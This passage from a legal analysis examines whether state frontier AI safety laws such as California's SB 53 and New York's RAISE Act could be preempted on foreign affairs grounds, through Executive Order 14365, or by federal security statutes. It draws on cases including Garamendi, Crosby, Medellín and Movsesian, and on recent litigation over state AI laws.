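No appeals court reviewed the decision. The Ninth Circuit put Montana's appeal on hold while TikTok fought a separate federal law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Montana’s TikTok Ban Goes Before the Ninth Circuit*. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. A year later TikTok completed a sale that left ByteDance with a 19.9 percent stake, according to Route Fifty's *The first-in-the-nation TikTik ban that wasn’t* (2026). The two sides agreed the sale triggered the clause voiding Montana's ban, and TikTok dropped its suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Drops Montana-Ban Challenge After Joint-Venture Formation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the appeal, lists it as dismissed as moot. *Alario* therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts may find persuasive but need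 not follow.

### How other courts treat the doctrine

Courts outside the Ninth Circuit have used the doctrine less, and they often avoid it when they can decide a case on another ground. In *National Foreign Trade Council v. Natsios* (1999), the First Circuit relied partly on the doctrine to strike down Massachusetts' Burma law. The Supreme Court affirmed in *Crosby*, but only because the state law obstructed a federal statute. In 2023, a New Jersey trial court discussed the dormant doctrine in a case about the state's sanctions on companies linked to Russia, but it ruled on conflict with federal sanctions and left the broader question undecided, according to Deeks and Eichensehr.

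Neutrality between countries has mattered in other cases too. In *Trojan Technologies v. Pennsylvania* (1990), the Third Circuit upheld a state rule requiring public projects to use American steel. The rule hurt foreign producers, but it treated them all alike and gave state officials no opportunity to judge their governments.

Courts disagree about how to treat a state's security motive. In 2023 a federal judge in Florida refused to block a state law restricting land purchases by people domiciled in China and several other countries. According to Deeks and Eichensehr, the judge saw the law as motivated by security rather than by a desire to pressure foreign governments, and counted that in the state's favor. A few months later, Judge Molloy counted much the same motive against Montana. The Eleventh Circuit then blocked the Florida law for the plaintiffs while their appeal was pending, but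 it relied on the federal statute governing reviews of foreign investment.

These differences have not produced a direct conflict between the appeals courts. When opponents of the Glendale statue sought Supreme Court review, the City of Glendale (2017) argued in its brief that they had conceded this. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) describes the doctrine as "controversial and mostly moribund" and notes that Colorado's courts rejected a version of it in a climate lawsuit that the Supreme Court agreed to review in February 2026.

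### Whether judges should have this power

The best-known academic attack on the doctrine is *Federal Courts, Foreign Affairs, and Federalism* (1997), by the law professor Jack Goldsmith. He argued that it lacks a sound basis in the Constitution's text, structure or history, and that judges are poorly equipped to determine which state laws harm foreign relations. Congress and the president know far more about that, and they can override a troublesome state law by statute or treaty. On this view, when Congress leaves a state law alone, courts should not assume that the country needs protection from it.

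The four dissenters in *Garamendi* expressed similar doubts. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for them that the Court had not relied on *Zschernig* since deciding it and that she would not revive it. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Movsesian* renewed the argument. Opinio Juris' *Ninth Circuit Embraces Foreign Affairs Field Preemption* (2012), posted the next day, predicted that the decision would be a "controversial blockbuster".

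Some scholars argued that *Movsesian* conflicted with *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not by itself force Texas to set aside its own procedural rules. Noorbaloochi (2015) disagreed in the *American University Law Review*, arguing that the facts of *Medellín* were highly unusual. Still, it is odd that federal silence could override state law in *Movsesian* when a president's explicit instruction could not in *Medellín*.

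Justice Potter Stewart gave the best defense of the doctrine in his *Zschernig* concurrence, which Justice William Brennan joined. He saw the case as being about the "basic allocation of power between the States and the Nation", which could not change with "the shifting winds at the State Department". The government's assurance that Oregon was doing no harm was therefore irrelevant, since a law that seemed harmless one year might cause a dispute the next.

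A supporter of the doctrine could add that the federal government sometimes has good reason to stay silent. For example, a president might not want to ask Congress to strike down a state's condemnation of Turkey, because the request would send a message to Turkey and to Armenian Americans. States also have uneven incentives, because a state gets the political credit for a gesture against a foreign government while the whole country bears any retaliation.

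These arguments work best against a state law that is mainly a statement about another country, since striking it down takes away little of the state's ordinary authority. They are much weaker against a safety law that happens to affect foreigners, because striking it down would remove real protection for residents to avoid a diplomatic harm that nobody has shown. Footnote 11 makes roughly that distinction, which is the most defensible version of the doctrine. The Supreme Court could abolish the doctrine or narrow it further, but until then a federal trial judge in California has to apply *Movsesian*. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal judges in New York or Illinois, or California's own state courts.

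### Applying the test to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Under the *Movsesian* test, a challenger to SB 53 would first have to show that California has no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility. The text makes that difficult because it frames the law as a public safety measure and treats developers from every country alike. New York's act shares both features.

The California insurance law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Garamendi* was also a disclosure law. In a passage Graber quoted, the Court doubted that the law was really about insurance because it covered only policies that European companies had sold to Europeans in Europe at least 55 years earlier. SB 53, by contrast, requires disclosure about current products and risks, much as state laws on chemicals or food do.

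The small number of companies covered should not change this. A challenger could point out that the main duties fall on a handful of developers, and that Molloy faulted Montana for targeting a single company. But Montana chose that company largely because of who owned it, while California chose its targets by computing power and revenue, both plausible measures of how much damage a company's models could do.

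Neither the finding about California's lead in AI nor Governor Newsom's description of the law as a blueprint amounts to a foreign policy, though a challenger would probably also quote both. In the Glendale case, a council member said the statue would "put the city of Glendale on the international map", and Wardlaw held that even that ambition was consistent with a city's traditional role.

The weapons clause gives the challenger a stronger argument, because preventing the spread of biological and nuclear weapons has long been a federal concern. A judge who followed Molloy's broad statement about national security could conclude that states have no role in it. The better answer is the one Molloy gave about terrorism. The laws address the harm done, whether the attacker is a foreign agent or a local chemist.

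If a court found that a state had no serious claim, the challenger would still have to prove intrusion. The laws will certainly affect foreign companies, some of which may have to publish safety frameworks they would not otherwise have written. A Japanese automaker can also be sued in American state courts when its cars injure people. *Clark* treated such effects as incidental, and the AI laws impose the same duties on American competitors.

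The frameworks and reports also give state officials little reason to evaluate foreign governments, which was the main problem in the Oregon case. To enforce SB 53, California's attorney general would ask whether a company published its framework and followed it. The attorney general would not need to consider whether the company's home country has an independent judiciary or friendly relations with the United States.

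SB 53 is more exposed than the RAISE Act in one respect because it has no territorial limit. On its face, it covers a company that trained a model in France and never offered it in California. Enforcing it against that company would be hard to defend as protecting Californians, and the French government could reasonably object. Courts could block that use of the law, or hold that California has no jurisdiction over the company, and leave the rest of the law in force. The territorial limit in New York's RAISE Act avoids most of this problem.

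On the present record, a dormant foreign affairs challenge to every application of either law should fail, probably at the first step.

### What would change the answer

New legislation could change the result under the first part of the test. If California added stricter duties for developers from China, or suspended those duties when a company's ownership changed, its law would start to resemble Montana's. Speeches in the legislature could also count against the law, because Molloy treated lawmakers' comments about the Chinese Communist Party as evidence of purpose. States that have kept the Chinese model DeepSeek off government devices are closer to Montana than California or New York are, although a state has more freedom over its own equipment than over private companies.

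How a state enforces its AI law could matter even if the text stayed the same. The Oregon law failed because of how judges had applied it, a record that took years of decisions to build. A comparable record for an AI law might show that an attorney general pursued only Chinese developers for lapses that American companies also committed. It might also show that state officials used the safety incident reports each state will publish to blame a foreign government for stealing a model's weights. None of the laws requires officials to make such accusations, and a court could forbid the practice while leaving the reporting duty in place.

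Evidence of diplomatic harm would bear on the second part of the test. After *Gingery*, a foreign government's complaint would not be enough on its own, so a challenger would also want to show that the complaint had consequences, such as retaliation against American companies. The states' case would be stronger if allies made no complaint or adopted similar rules themselves.

The Trump administration could also tell a court that a state AI law is damaging its diplomacy. A general assertion should carry limited weight, since the Court did not treat the government's view as decisive in either *Clark* or *Zschernig*. A sworn statement from a State Department official who named the negotiation and explained the damage would be much harder to dismiss. It would also give the challenger a federal policy with which to claim a conflict, but that claim would depend on whether the president can displace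 state law without Congress.

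## Whether a president's AI policy can displace state law

A president can sometimes displace state law without Congress. The Supreme Court has allowed this where the president made an agreement with a foreign government, and in *Garamendi* five justices went further and struck down a California law that none of the agreements mentioned. President Trump's policy on state AI laws is an executive order addressed to his own officials, so someone using it to challenge a state AI law would need a court to extend *Garamendi* considerably.

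### Agreements with foreign governments

An executive agreement, which the president makes without the Senate's consent, first overrode state law in *United States v. Belmont* (1937). Before the Russian Revolution, a Russian metal company had deposited money with August Belmont, a New York banker. The Soviet government nationalized the company and claimed the deposit. In 1933, Soviet foreign minister Maxim Litvinov assigned such claims to the United States as part of the deal in which President Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet Union.

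Belmont's executors refused to pay, and the lower federal courts sided with them because New York's public policy opposed confiscation. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the president could make the agreement without the Senate's consent and that a state's policy could not defeat it.

In *United States v. Pink* (1942), New York's insurance superintendent held the remaining assets of a Russian insurance company's New York branch. The state's courts refused to hand the assets to the federal government because they would not apply Soviet nationalization decrees to property in New York. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could not reject part of the settlement on which the president had based his recognition of the Soviet government.

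The Court was more cautious in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To end the hostage crisis with Iran, the United States had promised to terminate American lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to arbitration. The justices upheld the president's suspension of the suits but stressed that their decision was narrow. They relied on signs that Congress had accepted the practice of settling claims this way, and on the claimants' ability to get meaningful relief from the arbitrators.

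*Belmont* and *Pink* rested on the 1933 agreement with the Soviet Union, and *Dames & Moore* rested on an agreement with Iran. Each agreement expressly disposed of particular legal claims, so a court that ignored it would have undone the deal.

### The California insurance law

During the Nazi period, many European insurers paid the value of Jewish customers' policies to the German government or never paid it at all. In the 1990s, Holocaust survivors and their heirs filed many lawsuits in American courts, and the companies' home governments protested. In July 2000, President Bill Clinton and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder signed an agreement under which Germany would set up a compensation fund of 10 billion marks, half from the government and half from German companies.

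The Germans wanted protection from further lawsuits in return. Clinton promised that the government would tell American courts that treating the fund as the only remedy served its foreign policy interests, and that it would use its "best efforts" to get states to respect that position. A voluntary international commission of European insurers, survivors' groups, Israel and American state insurance commissioners would handle insurance claims. The United States made similar agreements with Austria and France.

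California had already taken a different approach with its Holocaust Victim Insurance Relief Act of 1999, which required every insurer doing business in the state to disclose all policies that it or any related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The state would publish the details, including policyholders' names, in a registry. An insurer that did not comply would lose its license.

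Stuart Eizenstat, the deputy treasury secretary, objected at once. In November 1999 he wrote to California's governor and insurance commissioner that the act was damaging the commission and could derail the German agreement. The commissioner responded by announcing that insurers had to make the required disclosures, leave California or lose their licenses. Several insurers and a trade association sued.

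Souter's majority opinion accepted that executive agreements can preempt state law just as treaties can. If these agreements had expressly barred laws like California's, he wrote, the case would have been straightforward. But they had no preemption clause, so the insurers had to argue that California's law interfered with the foreign policy behind the agreements.

The Court found a clear conflict. Presidents had consistently encouraged European companies to volunteer money and information, while California threatened them. Souter wrote that California used an "iron fist" where the president had chosen "kid gloves". The disclosure duty was itself harmful because it demanded far more than the commission's rules did and the German government considered such publication illegal under its privacy laws. California and the president both wanted to compensate survivors, but their methods still conflicted.

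The majority considered it irrelevant whether California's approach would have worked better. It also gave little weight to the state's interest, because about 5,600 of the country's roughly 100,000 survivors were documented as living in California. Congress had neither approved nor rejected the president's policy, and Souter refused to treat its silence as disapproval, noting that bills resembling California's act had repeatedly failed in Congress.

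### The four dissenters

Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices Sandra Day O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer joined Souter. Justices John Paul Stevens, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, an unusual group, joined Justice Ginsburg's dissent.

Ginsburg accepted that executive agreements could preempt state law. But she pointed out that *Belmont*, *Pink* and *Dames & Moore* had enforced the agreements' explicit terms, while none of the agreements before the Court mentioned public disclosure. California's act did not require an insurer to pay anyone. A survivor could use the registry to find a policy and then take the claim to the international commission, so in her view the act could have helped the federal scheme.

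She also doubted that the commission was working, since it had resolved only 797 of 77,000 claims by November 2001. Her larger objection was to the majority's use of letters and testimony from individual officials to fill gaps in the agreements. She would have limited preemption to cases in which the president had "spoken clearly to the issue at hand".

The dissent has the better argument about the text. The German agreement expressly disclaimed any suggestion that American policy interests were in themselves a legal ground for dismissing a lawsuit, so it is odd that the same interests were enough to strike down a disclosure law. Denning and Ramsey (2004) were harsher, writing in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* that the decision "owes essentially nothing to prior cases or practice, except as rhetorical cover". Still, the majority had specific evidence. Federal officials had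 named the California law and the negotiation it threatened, and foreign governments had objected to the law.

*Garamendi* remains binding on every lower court, although all five justices in the majority have since left the Supreme Court.

### What a president cannot do alone

Nine years before *Garamendi*, in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Court upheld another California law, which taxed multinational companies on a share of their worldwide income. Britain and other countries had protested the method for years, and federal officials had opposed it in letters, court briefs and requests for legislation. Congress considered bills to stop it but passed none.

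Barclays, a British bank, challenged a state tax under the Constitution's foreign Commerce Clause, but the Court's ruling also matters to preemption. Ginsburg wrote for the majority that executive statements that "lack the force of law" could not invalidate a tax that Congress had condoned. She emphasized that the Constitution gives the power over foreign commerce to Congress, not the president.

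*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is a more serious obstacle to the administration because President George W. Bush had directly instructed the states. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death without telling him of his treaty right to contact Mexico's consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. Bush then issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply, but Texas refused to waive a rule that barred Medellín from raising the treaty violation so late.

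The Supreme Court ruled for Texas, 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the treaties requiring compliance with the international court were not self-executing, meaning that Congress had to pass a law before American courts could enforce them. The president could not make them enforceable on his own. Roberts agreed that good relations with Mexico and respect for international law were "plainly compelling" interests, but did not think they changed who makes domestic law.

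Roberts read *Belmont*, *Pink*, *Dames & Moore* and *Garamendi* as decisions about "a narrow set of circumstances", namely agreements that settle civil claims involving foreign governments or nationals. Presidents had made such agreements for nearly two centuries with Congress's knowledge. No similar tradition supported a president ordering state courts to reopen criminal cases.

Under this reading, *Garamendi* remains good law but is much harder to use outside claims settlement. A challenger could respond that Roberts was describing the earlier cases and did not need to decide how far executive agreements reach. That is fair, and some agreements outside claims settlement may well preempt state law. But a presidential policy with no agreement behind it is even further from anything the Court has approved.

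### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025. The order states that U.S. policy is to pursue "AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It objects to having 50 different regulatory regimes and singles out Colorado's AI law, which it claims forces models to produce false results.

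Its operative parts instruct federal officials, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. The attorney general must create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary must identify "onerous" ones and say when states that have them may lose certain broadband funds. Two White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that would override most state AI laws, but not those on child safety, data centers or states' own purchasing.

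The order does not require states to stop enforcing their laws or permit developers to ignore them. Ropes & Gray concludes that the order does not by itself preempt state law, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorized. The firm also concludes that companies must keep complying with state laws until a court strikes them down.

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, argues more broadly that the executive branch cannot preempt state law without a statute. That is slightly too broad, since *Belmont* and *Pink* allowed preemption through executive agreements. But the essay is right about the order, which does not rely on an executive agreement.

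The order also asks two agencies to look for ways to preempt state law under statutes that already exist. Neither route looks promising against a frontier AI statute:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on unfair and deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs". SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate documents and reports, so they require no such alterations. States also enforce their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC's ban, and courts have not traditionally read it to displace them.
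- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. That is much closer to what the frontier laws cover. But the preemption power that Congress gave the FCC in section 253 of the Communications Act concerns telecommunications services, and the order does not explain how an AI model would count as one.

If the FCC adopted a standard within its authority, a court could compare the state's rule with that federal rule, but the president's preference for such a standard is not itself a federal rule.

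The March 2026 legislative framework has even less legal force. According to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado*, the White House released it on March 20 and recommended that Congress adopt a unified federal approach and limit the rules states can impose on developers. A recommendation to Congress cannot preempt state law. The recommendation also helps states, which can argue that the White House would have little need to ask Congress for a national rule if the president had already made one.

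### Why SB 53 is not the insurance law again

SB 53 resembles the act in *Garamendi* in some obvious ways. Both are California disclosure laws backed by penalties, and New York has passed a law similar to each. Both also impose requirements where the federal government has favored cooperation. The June 2026 executive order on early government access to frontier models, for instance, calls for a voluntary framework. A challenger could argue that SB 53, like the act in *Garamendi*, uses an "iron fist" where the president has chosen "kid gloves."

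*Garamendi* differs from a dispute over Executive Order 14365 because it involved a president's agreement with a foreign government. Germany had agreed to fund compensation because it expected legal peace for its companies, and California's act threatened that peace. Executive Order 14365 concerns how American governments should treat AI companies, and it contains no promise to another country that SB 53 could cause the United States to break.

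The challenger's best reply is that AI policy is now foreign policy. The order refers to global dominance, and a court that followed *Garamendi* would not ask whether lighter regulation is the wisest way to stay ahead of China. But the Court in *Garamendi* deferred to the president's judgment about how to deal with foreign governments and companies. Extending that deference to any domestic policy with an international benefit would let a president cancel state taxes, labor laws and building codes by declaring that they weaken the country against its rivals.

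The evidence of conflict is also thinner. In his letters, Eizenstat identified one state law and explained how it was harming one negotiation. The executive order addresses state laws in general and singles out only Colorado's discrimination law. Federal officials could write a similar letter about SB 53, but unless they could point to a negotiation that the law was harming, the letter would be closer to the statements in *Barclays*.

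California has a stronger interest in SB 53 than it had in the law at issue in *Garamendi* (2003), because SB 53 concerns present-day risks to its residents. Under footnote 11 of that decision, the stronger interest would require a clearer conflict with federal policy. The Court in *Garamendi* found a clear conflict before it weighed the state's interest, but on the present record a challenger to SB 53 could not expect that finding.

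Souter emphasized that Congress had not acted on Holocaust insurance, but Congress has considered blocking state AI laws. The Senate stripped the moratorium on those laws from the 2025 budget bill, and Congress then declined to put a similar provision in the annual defense bill. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. California would argue that Trump is trying to block state laws by executive order after Congress refused to do so.

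The votes on the ten-year moratorium make it hard for the administration to claim that Congress has silently accepted its policy, as such acceptance was important in *Dames & Moore*. They do not show that Congress approved the frontier laws. Courts are wary of reading much into bills that fail, and a senator could have opposed the moratorium while disliking SB 53.

### International AI agreements

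A binding international agreement would give the administration a better case, but the existing documents offer little support. The United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024 but has not ratified it, so the treaty is not federal law. It also commits its parties to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law from AI's risks, so it would be a strange basis for removing a state's safety rules.

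The Technology Prosperity Deal, which the United States and Britain signed in September 2025, favors innovation and closer work between the two countries' AI institutes, but it is a memorandum of understanding that creates no legally binding obligations. Under *Medellín*, even a binding international obligation may need an act of Congress before it overrides state law.

Suppose instead that the United States and the European Union agreed to recognize each other's safety reports, and that the United States promised that participating companies would face no separate disclosure duties in any state. SB 53 would then conflict with the agreement's terms, as New York's policy did in *Belmont*. A court would still have to decide whether the president could make that promise alone. Presidents have long settled claims with foreign countries, but they do not have the same history of agreeing to displace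 state safety laws without Congress.

Congress has usually kept some control over agreements of that kind. When it approved the World Trade Organization agreements in 1994, it allowed only the federal government, not companies, to challenge a state law in court for violating them. An AI agreement backed by similar legislation would be much safer in court than one based on the president's authority alone, because the preemption would come from Congress.

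### The Justice Department's task forces

On January 9, 2026, the attorney general created the task force that the executive order required. Its founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that are inconsistent with the president's policy. The task force draws members from the department's leadership offices, the solicitor general's office and the Civil Division, and it consults White House advisers about which laws to challenge.

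The memo lists three grounds for lawsuits: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, and that it is "otherwise unlawful". The memo does not name foreign affairs preemption, though it would fit within the last category. It quotes the order's claim that AI leadership promotes national security, but only to explain the policy, not as a legal theory.

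The task force can support a company's lawsuit, or the federal government can sue a state directly. Sovereign immunity, which often protects states from private suits, does not block a suit by the United States. The government must still show that the state law injures it, and Ropes & Gray expects courts to look closely at this because the order concedes that no national AI standard exists. In recent direct suits over state immigration and gun laws, the Justice Department could point to federal statutes on the same subject.

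Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported on November 6 that the Justice Department has a newer task force, which will coordinate its AI-related prosecutions and civil cases. The group will also be the department's chief contact with the Super Intelligence Force at the White House. Unlike the January group, which deals with state action on AI, the new one deals with how people use the technology.

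The distinction matters for preemption because federal enforcement against AI misuse does not by itself displace state law. State and federal prosecutors can both pursue fraud or hacking, for example. The November group could help a challenger indirectly if its work led to binding federal duties for developers, but those duties would need statutory authority.

### The Colorado lawsuit

The January task force's policy reached court in xAI's challenge to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI made four claims: that the law violated the First Amendment, interfered with interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and denied equal protection. xAI did not claim foreign affairs preemption.

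In its equal protection claim, the Justice Department argued that Colorado pressed companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In the press release announcing its intervention, the department (2026) quoted Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate saying that such laws "threaten national and economic security". A judge cannot find a state law preempted on the basis of that statement, and the department did not ask for preemption on that basis.

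Bloomberg Government reported that the court's order pausing the case protected companies from investigation and penalties for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Companies must follow the replacement law, SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

The dispute continued after Colorado replaced its law. Sequeira (2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*) reported in July that a new federal proposal still singled out the repealed law. On October 8, Mills (2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*) reported that xAI's lawsuit was continuing, enforcement was suspended, and a hearing on the state's proposed rules was due on October 26. No judge had yet ruled on xAI's claims.

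The department has also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported the filing in August. xAI challenges the ban only on First Amendment grounds, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On September 4 the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and did not discuss whether its claim was likely to succeed. xAI appealed the same day.

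An earlier xAI lawsuit, filed in December 2025, is closer in subject to SB 53. It challenges AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A district judge declined to block the law, and by late April 2026 the case was before the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings will also govern any federal challenge to SB 53 in California.

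## Whether a state AI law obstructs a federal security statute

Obstacle preemption requires an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress authorized, and Executive Order 14365 is neither. The challenger has to show what Congress was trying to achieve and how the state law gets in the way. In the leading security case, *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*, the Supreme Court struck down a state law that had the same goal as the federal statute.

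### The Massachusetts Burma law

In June 1996, Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying goods or services from companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule. State officials kept a list of those companies, and agencies could buy from them only in a few cases, such as when an agency needed medical supplies or when every other bid was more than 10 percent higher.

Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions. The federal act cut off most aid to the Burmese government and denied visas to its officials. It let the president ban new investment by Americans if repression continued, and it let him suspend any of the sanctions for national security reasons. It also directed him to work out a joint strategy with other countries. President Clinton banned new investment in May 1997.

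The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group with 34 members on the Massachusetts list, sued the state. In his opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Souter examined the federal act as a whole to determine its purposes and intended effects, and found that the state law would frustrate them in three ways.

The first conflict was with the president's control over the sanctions, which Congress had let him tighten, loosen or suspend as events in Burma changed. The Massachusetts boycott took effect at once and had no end date, so the president could not offer Burma full relief in exchange for reform. This left him with "less to offer and less economic and diplomatic leverage".

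The state also punished conduct that Congress had chosen to leave alone. The federal investment ban covered only Americans and only new investment, and it exempted contracts to buy or sell goods, services and technology. Massachusetts also penalized foreign companies and companies that had invested in Burma years earlier.

Finally, the state law made it harder for the president to build an international coalition. The European Union and Japan filed complaints against the United States at the World Trade Organization. A State Department official said that high-level talks with the Europeans had often been about the Massachusetts law instead of Burma.

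Massachusetts argued that it shared Congress's goal and that some companies could comply with both laws. Souter answered that a "common end hardly neutralizes conflicting means". Congress had decided both whom to pressure and how much, so a state that applied more pressure was overriding part of that decision. The state also argued that Congress had known about its law and left it in place. Souter gave that little weight, because Congress may stay silent when it expects courts to apply the ordinary rules of implied preemption.

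Peter Spiro (2000) wrote in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law* that the Court's ruling rested on "narrow, non-constitutional grounds", and he doubted that it would be the last word on states and foreign policy.

A challenger to SB 53 would quote the statement in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* that a common end "hardly neutralizes conflicting means," since California and the federal government both want to prevent AI catastrophes. But Massachusetts lost that case because Congress had set a level of pressure on Burma and the state exceeded it. If a federal law sets only a minimum, a stricter state law does not exceed any limit Congress set.

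### Sanctions on Russia

New Jersey passed a similar law in March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It barred state agencies from contracting with companies based in Russia or Belarus, or any company under common ownership with one. The law would expire when the president revoked a particular set of federal sanctions, so it avoided the Massachusetts law's problem of having no end date.

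The law still failed when a company challenged it in federal district court in New Jersey (*Kyocera Document Solutions America, Inc. v. Division of Administration*, 2023). The company sold office equipment and had been based in New Jersey for more than 40 years. It did no business in Russia, but its Japanese parent also owned a Russian subsidiary. In July 2023, the state told the company that it would go on the prohibited list and lose its contract.

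Judge Robert Kirsch compared New Jersey's law with the federal sanctions, which targeted selected industries, regions and people that supported the war. Kyocera complied with all the federal sanctions, but the state law still reached it, though its only connection to the war was a shared owner. He held that the state had upset a federal choice about whom to sanction, and he barred it from blacklisting Kyocera. He did not strike down the law in all its applications.

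New Jersey argued that it was only choosing its suppliers, as any customer may. Kirsch rejected this because the law's sponsors had openly said they wanted to punish Russia. The Supreme Court had already refused in *Crosby* to excuse a state on the ground that it was spending money rather than regulating. The same reasoning would apply to a state that used its purchasing rules to punish AI companies for their foreign ties.

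In the most aggressive part of the opinion, Kirsch wrote that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most modern sanctions, could preempt New Jersey's law by itself, though he also relied on several statutes about Russia. Three weeks earlier, Judge Molloy had rejected a claim under the same act in the case about Montana's TikTok ban.

Kirsch may have gone too far. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Federal Court Enjoins New Jersey Statute Sanctioning Russia* called the case "somewhat weaker" than *Crosby*, because Congress had given the president much more detailed instructions about negotiating over Burma. Even if Kirsch was right, the emergency powers act is a weak basis for preempting California's SB 53. The act lets the president control transactions in which foreign countries or their nationals have an interest, while SB 53 does not tell anyone whom to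 trade with.

### Chinese buyers of Florida land

Florida's 2023 land law let an appeals court consider a state ban separately from a state reporting duty. The law barred most people domiciled in China from buying property in the state unless they were U.S. citizens or permanent residents. It also made them register property they already owned and made every buyer of Florida land sign an affidavit of compliance. Four Chinese citizens living in Florida and a real estate broker sued.

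The federal statute in the case was the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. It allows the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to review foreign purchases of land near military bases and other sensitive sites, and the president to block them. The act exempts purchases of a single home.

In *Yifan Shen v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2025), a 2–1 majority of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held that none of the plaintiffs had standing to challenge the purchase ban, so it did not rule on whether federal law preempts the ban. Most of the individual plaintiffs planned to stay in Florida indefinitely, so the majority considered them domiciled there and outside the ban. The one still domiciled in China had no definite plan to buy. A buyer with such a plan could raise the preemption question again.

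The majority did rule on the registration and affidavit rules, and it found no conflict. Judge Robert Luck wrote that the rules did not block any transaction that federal law allowed or interfere with the committee's reviews, and that, if anything, they would give federal officials more information. He also noted that Florida had listed only countries the federal government already treated as threats.

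Luck drew on two of the same court's earlier Florida cases. In 2010, the court upheld a rule that stopped state universities from using state-provided money for travel to countries the federal government had designated as sponsors of terrorism. In 2013, it blocked a law that barred companies with ties to Cuba from bidding on public contracts, because the law penalized business that federal sanctions permitted.

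Judge Charles Wilson dissented. He thought the outcomes in *Crosby* and the Cuba case depended on the state laws being broader and harsher than the federal ones, and he saw the same defects in Florida's law. It covered single homes, which Congress had exempted. It also banned whole categories of buyers, while federal officials review one purchase at a time and can negotiate safeguards. He also worried that a different land law in every state would weaken the president's position in dealing with other countries.

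Wilson's dissent makes a strong argument against the purchase ban but a weak one against the reporting rules. Luck pointed out that Wilson never explained how a registration form obstructs a federal review. Most of the disagreement was therefore about the purchase ban, which the majority declined to rule on.

Courts have also split over outright bans in other states. According to Wilson, a federal judge in Texas found no preemption of a state law restricting infrastructure deals with companies tied to China and three other countries. In *Jones Eagle LLC v. Ward* (2024), a federal judge in the Eastern District of Arkansas found that the federal review process probably preempted Arkansas's limits on foreign ownership of farmland and digital mining businesses. Both rulings were on appeal in November 2025.

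SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act look more like Florida's reporting rules than its purchase ban. They require documents and reports but do not block a model's release or forbid a sale. This helps the states but does not fully protect them, because the Holocaust insurance law preempted in *Garamendi* was also a disclosure law. A duty to disclose can obstruct a federal program that depends on keeping the information private.

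An AI developer should be able to establish standing more easily than the home buyers who challenged Florida's alien ownership law. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law* explains that the cost of registering was enough to let one plaintiff sue, and a large developer already spends money to comply with SB 53.

### Justice Thomas's objection

Justice Clarence Thomas thinks courts should abandon obstacle preemption. He explained why in *Wyeth v. Levine*, a 2009 drug-labeling case in which he agreed with the result but not the majority's reasoning. He argued that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to laws, meaning text that both houses of Congress passed and the president signed, and not to purposes that judges infer from hearings, agency statements or Congress's failure to act.

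He also argued that statutes are compromises. Congress may want safer cars but also want to limit their cost, and the text reflects the balance it chose. A judge who picks one purpose and strikes down every state law that hinders it may give that purpose's supporters more than Congress agreed to.

Other justices have moved toward this position. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, warned against preempting state law based on a "brooding federal interest". Gorsuch joined Thomas in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) in urging the Court to abandon the doctrine.

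The majority in *Garcia* did not go that far, but it limited what can count as an obstacle. Kansas had prosecuted three men for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took jobs. The men argued that the prosecutions interfered with federal control over the employment of immigrants. Justice Samuel Alito replied that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers.

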